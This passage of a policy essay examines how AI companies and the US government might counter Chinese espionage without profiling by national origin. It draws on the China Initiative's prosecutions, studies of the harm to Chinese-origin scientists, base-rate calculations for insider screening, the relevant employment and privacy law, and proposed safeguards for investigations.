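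Reporting rules do not guarantee that companies will be open. Companies cleared for classified work already have to report suspicious contacts, but they have recently filed fewer reports, which may mean that some are staying silent. A company that fears punishment may also search less carefully for a breach. Congress could reduce that incentive by penalising concealment more heavily than the breach itself.

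Officials can also pressure companies without passing a rule. In December, news reports said that AI companies had paused cryptography research under pressure from the NSA. Reuters reported in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the agency was considering mandatory clearances for sensitive work in the field and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. The NSA denied slowing technology down. If the reports are right, the companies gave up some freedom without the public process and right of appeal that usually come with regulation.

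A binding standard could also cost the government much less than a subsidy. In the earlier example, a company that chose its own level of security would spend 11 units and have expected losses of 10, for a total of 21. If the law made it spend 23, its expected losses would fall to 3 and its total would rise to 26. The government could compensate it for the difference with 5 units, instead of paying 16 to persuade it to spend the same amount voluntarily. But officials would need the companies' own records of attacks and defences to know that 23 was the right level.

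## Nationality, privacy and civil liberties

When a government concentrates on China, its investigators study the Ministry of State Security, including its officers and cover companies. Much of what they learn concerns people with ties to China, because the ministry often approaches such people. Investigators may then start to treat the ties themselves as grounds for suspicion. An engineer may look like a risk for something as ordinary as phoning her mother in Chengdu every Sunday.

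Stereotypes make this mistake easier to make. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes how a stereotype of Asians as highly competent but cold and untrustworthy combines with a widely shared view of China as a national threat. To someone who holds both views, a successful Chinese American scientist can look like a capable enemy.

A company can base its security rules on conduct and access rather than national origin. It might run extra checks on everyone who can copy model weights, and open an inquiry when anyone uploads training code to a personal account. A rule based on origin might require extra checks on every employee born in China. That rule would have covered Linwei Ding, along with many honest engineers, but not the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. Employees can also avoid an inquiry under the upload rule by obeying it, but they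 have no way to avoid checks based on birthplace. Foreign ties still matter under a conduct rule if an employee has done something wrong, such as concealing that a Chinese state laboratory pays them a salary.

A government can concentrate on Chinese intelligence without treating Chinese people as suspects. The United States had trouble doing this when it last organised prosecutions around one country.

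### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018. He wanted prosecutors to prioritize trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China. He also wanted them to look for "non-traditional collectors", the government's term for researchers, students and others who gather technology for Beijing without being intelligence officers.

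The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case or published a complete list, so counts differ. Yu (2024), in the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, counts 148 individual defendants. The journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao found 77 cases by December 2021, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly nine in ten defendants had Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but many of the others were out of reach in China.

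The cases included hacking, smuggling and theft from companies. By 2020, about half of the new cases involved "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had not disclosed a Chinese job or grant on an official form. The department counted 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions by September 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Other counts put the number of academics charged at about two dozen.

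| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Ministry of State Security officer | Conspiring and attempting to steal aviation secrets | Convicted in 2021; 20 years in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about a Chinese talent programme; tax offences | Convicted in 2021; two days in jail and six months' home confinement |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a position at a Chinese university | Convicted on four counts in 2022; a judge threw out three and an appeals court the last |
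| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding ties to a Chinese university from NASA | Hung jury, then acquittal by the judge in 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding ties to China in grant applications | Charges dropped in January 2022 |
| Five visiting scientists | Hiding military service on visa applications | Charges dropped in July 2021 |

Several cases against academics collapsed because of mistakes that someone could have found before the arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen after officials at the Energy Department, which had funded him, said he had not been required to disclose the ties in question. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. At Hu's trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put him on the no-fly list. Law360's *'Overheated'* reported that court documents showed disagreement within the FBI about whether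 to prosecute the visiting scientists and doubts about whether they had broken the law.

Such errors began before 2018. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, describe the 2015 case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist whom the government accused of sharing with China the design of a device called a pocket heater. The designs he sent were for something else. Gorski and Toomey represented Xi in a lawsuit against the government, so they are not neutral, but prosecutors did drop the charges.

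The law-review study *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* used the names of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act to infer their ancestry. The share identified as being of Chinese descent rose from 17 per cent in 1997 to 2009 to 52 per cent after 2009. The rise could reflect bias, an increase in Chinese theft, or a decision to investigate more of it.

Conviction rates help to separate these explanations. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, courts should convict people of different ancestry at similar rates. A study of cases from 1996 to 2020 found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to face charges under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted, MIT Technology Review reported. That suggests prosecutors brought weaker cases against them. But defendants who flee to China also lower the conviction rate, and the study's publisher,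 the Committee of 100, is an association of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns on the issue.

### Why the Justice Department ended it

Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said the department had acted out of "genuine national security concerns". But he added that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create the impression that prosecutors used a lower standard for people with ties to China, though he did not concede that they had. The grouping had also discouraged scientists and damaged trust among the people Beijing was most likely to threaten, whose help the department needed.

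A strategy that covered China, Russia, Iran and North Korea replaced the Initiative. Olsen said that "there is no one threat that is unique to a single adversary", but that China's government "stands apart". The department therefore still ranked China first, but no longer organised its cases under a China label.

The new rules for academic cases probably mattered more to a wrongly suspected scientist than the change of label. Olsen's division would supervise these cases and consider whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission had mattered to the grant, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. Prosecutors could leave minor cases to civil or administrative penalties. A scientist who voluntarily corrected a form would be less likely to face charges. Without rules like these, a strategy covering four countries could have extended the same suspicion to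 Russian and Iranian scientists.

### Effects on scientists

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

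These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that it probably exaggerates the Initiative's harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Few scientists who think about leaving do so, and returns to China had been rising for years before 2018.

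*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used publication records, which do not depend on who chooses to answer a survey. It studied a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. In August 2018 the NIH began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 at least 214 scientists had come under investigation, about 90 per cent of them over links to China.

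Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 life scientists who had published with co-authors in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. After 2018, scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2 per cent fewer medical papers relative to the others, and citations to their medical papers fell by about 10 per cent. The declines were larger for scientists of Asian heritage. The pandemic may explain some of the difference, but the decline began in 2019. The NIH's director later acknowledged that Asian American colleagues "may feel targeted and alienated", according to *Pandora's Box*.

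Scientists also lost research money. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,926 American-based scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to a matched group of 13,685 who had worked with other countries. The first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. Changing research topic reduced the loss for many of them, but not for those of Asian descent. The study measures the effect of US-China tensions in general, so the Initiative accounts for only part of this loss.

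In response, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). None of these studies estimates how much theft the investigations prevented, so they establish that the investigations did harm but cannot show whether the benefit outweighed it.

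### The defenders' case and attempts at revival

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, defended the Initiative by pointing to the scale of Chinese theft, telling Congress in April 2021 that the bureau's economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government had increased by 1,300 per cent over a few years. The increase partly reflects how hard the FBI was looking. Defenders can also point to the convictions of Xu, an intelligence officer who tried to steal secrets, and Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent and lied to investigators. A programme that covers hackers and officers living in China will also have a low conviction rate, even if its evidence is good.

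The successful and failed cases in the table began differently. In Xu's case, investigators knew of an attempt to obtain a company's technology and followed the man behind it. In most of the failed academic cases, they started with a scientist's links to China and looked for an offence. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a future programme could concentrate on China and still avoid many of the Initiative's mistakes.

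In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package whose accompanying report directed the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary against China, but lawmakers removed it in January 2026, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails* attributes the removal to opposition from universities and Asian American groups.

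Some lawyers think a similar campaign is under way without the name. In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers linked to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Agents had searched some clients' homes and stopped others at the border, but most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher hears from people who are in trouble, so his caseload cannot show how common these investigations are. Prosecution statistics would not show this either, because they leave out investigations that don't lead to charges.

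### Chinese researchers in American AI

Frontier AI companies do not appear to publish the share of their researchers who come from China. The nearest public figure comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which uses a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 27 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 31 per cent in the United States. The sample includes university researchers, and many of those educated in China may now be American citizens.

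*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report, says that "a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals" and warns that China uses people's family and financial ties to obtain intelligence, including from American citizens. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, but the report's summary doesn't give the percentage of researchers who are Chinese nationals or cite a case of an AI researcher coerced in this way.

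Coercion is well documented. Olsen described a campaign in which Chinese agents brought a man's elderly father to the United States to warn the son what would happen if he did not return to China. The son was not an engineer with access to secrets, but agents could threaten an engineer's parents in the same way.

An engineer under this kind of pressure is a victim who needs help. Her employer could offer a confidential contact, legal advice and a temporary change of duties. Two-person approval for copying model weights would also make such threats less useful.

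A company that treats these employees as suspects may lose them. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 sample and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, while ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI. The United States made a more damaging mistake in 1950, when it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

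Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 270 of them from China, and suspicion drives away one in ten of that group. The company loses 27 people who know how it trains its models. If a third of them take that knowledge to Chinese competitors, perhaps without breaking any law, those nine people could do more harm than the single spy the company was trying to find.

More Chinese researchers now have good jobs available at home. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. These figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. In 2026 more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists in various fields left American posts for jobs in China, according to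 Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Better Chinese laboratories and salaries probably explain much of this movement, so ending suspicion would not reverse it completely.

The United States still gains far more from the exchange of AI researchers than China does. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher had moved in the opposite direction. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, argues that restrictions on academic exchange therefore weaken the American supply of talent more than they harm China.

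### Why most alarms would be false

Spies are so rare among employees that even an accurate screen would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are foreign agents, and its screen catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The screen would catch four agents, miss one, and flag about 100 innocent employees, so only about one in 26 of the people flagged would be an agent.

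If each alarm takes 40 hours to investigate, the company needs two full-time investigators for a year. If it repeats the screen every year and the errors fall on people at random each time, it will wrongly flag about 480 people, nearly 10 per cent of its innocent staff, at least once in five years.

Someone might propose screening only employees with ties to China. Suppose 1,500 employees have such ties, including four of the five agents. The table compares this plan with two ways of screening the whole staff.

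| Plan | Agents found, on average | Innocent people flagged | Agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone once | 4.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Screen only staff with ties to China | 3.2 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Screen everyone, then give those flagged a second, equally accurate check | 3.2 | 2 | 1.8 |

Some people find screening by origin attractive because it raises the share of alarms that are correct from one in 26 to about one in ten. But a second check on everyone flagged finds as many agents and wrongly accuses two people instead of 30. It also covers agents with no connection to China, whom a foreign service would have good reason to recruit if it learned of the narrower screen.

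The second check works this well only if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If a computer flags an engineer for phoning China and the reviewer finds the same calls suspicious, the review adds almost nothing. The reviewer needs different evidence, such as whether the engineer opened files that her work did not require.

### What the law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from treating people differently because of their national origin. It protects foreign citizens working in the United States as well as Americans. A company that gave extra security checks only to staff born in China would probably break this law, even if it dismissed no one.

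Title VII allows employers to treat people differently by citizenship unless this has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A 1986 immigration law bans most citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing, but it mainly protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. A company can therefore usually decline to hire anyone who needs a work visa, but it takes a serious legal risk if it turns away only Chinese applicants. It may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires this.

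Export controls sometimes require a company to ask about citizenship. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law can treat this as an export to China that needs a licence. Showing it to a Chinese-born permanent resident does not count as an export, so the rule does not depend on ancestry. Employers' checks can still go beyond what the rule requires. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

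The Constitution limits the government more than it limits companies. Courts rarely allow the government to treat people differently because of race or ancestry, but they give the federal government much more freedom over visas and the admission of foreigners. The Fourth Amendment protects people living in the United States, including foreigners, from unreasonable searches. Agents generally need a warrant to search a home or phone, although border officers can search travellers' devices without one.

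The Fourth Amendment does not usually apply when a private company searches its own laptops, but it can if the company is acting for the government. If the FBI asked a company to search an employee's belongings because agents lacked a warrant, a court might treat the search as the government's own.

Companies have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. Federal law restricts the interception of private messages, but employers usually get employees' consent through a written policy. New York requires notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees some rights to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. Britain and the European Union require a legal ground for monitoring and give special protection to data on ethnic origin, so a company with an office in London or Paris cannot simply apply its American policy there. In any of these places, monitoring that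 is lawful for the whole staff may be unlawful if the company uses it only on Chinese employees.

### Safeguards

If inquiries required a stated factual basis, investigators would have to write down what a person had done before they could open one. "He has relatives in Shanghai and once worked at a Chinese university" would not be enough, but "he copied 300 files unrelated to his project" would. This requirement would take little effort and prevent many weak cases. It would not have stopped the agent in Hu's case, who used false information, unless someone else had checked his claims.

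Independent review provides a check on the investigation. The reviewer should not work for the investigator's manager or benefit from a successful case, and should ask an expert whether the apparent offence is actually an offence. An early call to the Energy Department might have prevented Chen's arrest. Review takes time, however, and a spy could leave with secrets before it ends. A company can reduce this risk by temporarily limiting the employee's access to the files in question, while keeping them on full pay and not telling colleagues about the suspicion.

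**Limits on data use** would stop a company that collects information to catch spies from using it to judge employees' performance or help immigration officers. They should also set a date for deleting the files of people whom investigators have cleared. Otherwise, an old false alarm could make the next one look more convincing. Investigators will object that a contact that seemed harmless may turn out to matter years later. A company could seal a few such records and require a reviewer's permission to open them.

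An appeal gives the accused person a chance to supply an innocent explanation. Federal rules give people who lose a security clearance written reasons and a way to challenge them, as far as secrecy permits. Under those rules, having foreign relatives is one factor, considered alongside the nature of the relationship and the risk of coercion. An AI company could use the same approach for staff who fail a government-assisted check. If the evidence is classified, a cleared lawyer could examine it on the employee's behalf. This protects the employee less than seeing the evidence would, but more than a refusal without reasons.

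**Published error rates** would be the hardest to produce. A company can count the people it flagged and later cleared, and an outside auditor can check whether staff of Chinese origin are more likely to be among them. Nobody can count the spies the screen missed, but the company could estimate that number by asking a few volunteers to imitate a spy's behaviour and recording how many the screen flags. It should publish only totals, perhaps combining several years, so that foreign services and colleagues cannot work out individual cases.

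The June 2026 memorandum that offers AI companies help with vetting says little about protections of this kind. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some government uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. The new memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, criticised it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for giving agencies little guidance on how to do so.

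EPIC also objects to a phrase about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because permanent residents and other non-citizens have rights too. The wording cannot remove rights that come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, but an official who relied on it might take less care with the foreign researchers whom a focus on China is most likely to affect.

EPIC's criticism mainly concerns the government's use of AI, which could include screening. An AI system could cheaply check the messages and travel of every employee at every frontier company. If those companies had 50,000 staff in total and the system wrongly flagged 2 per cent, someone would have to review the cases of about 1,000 innocent people.
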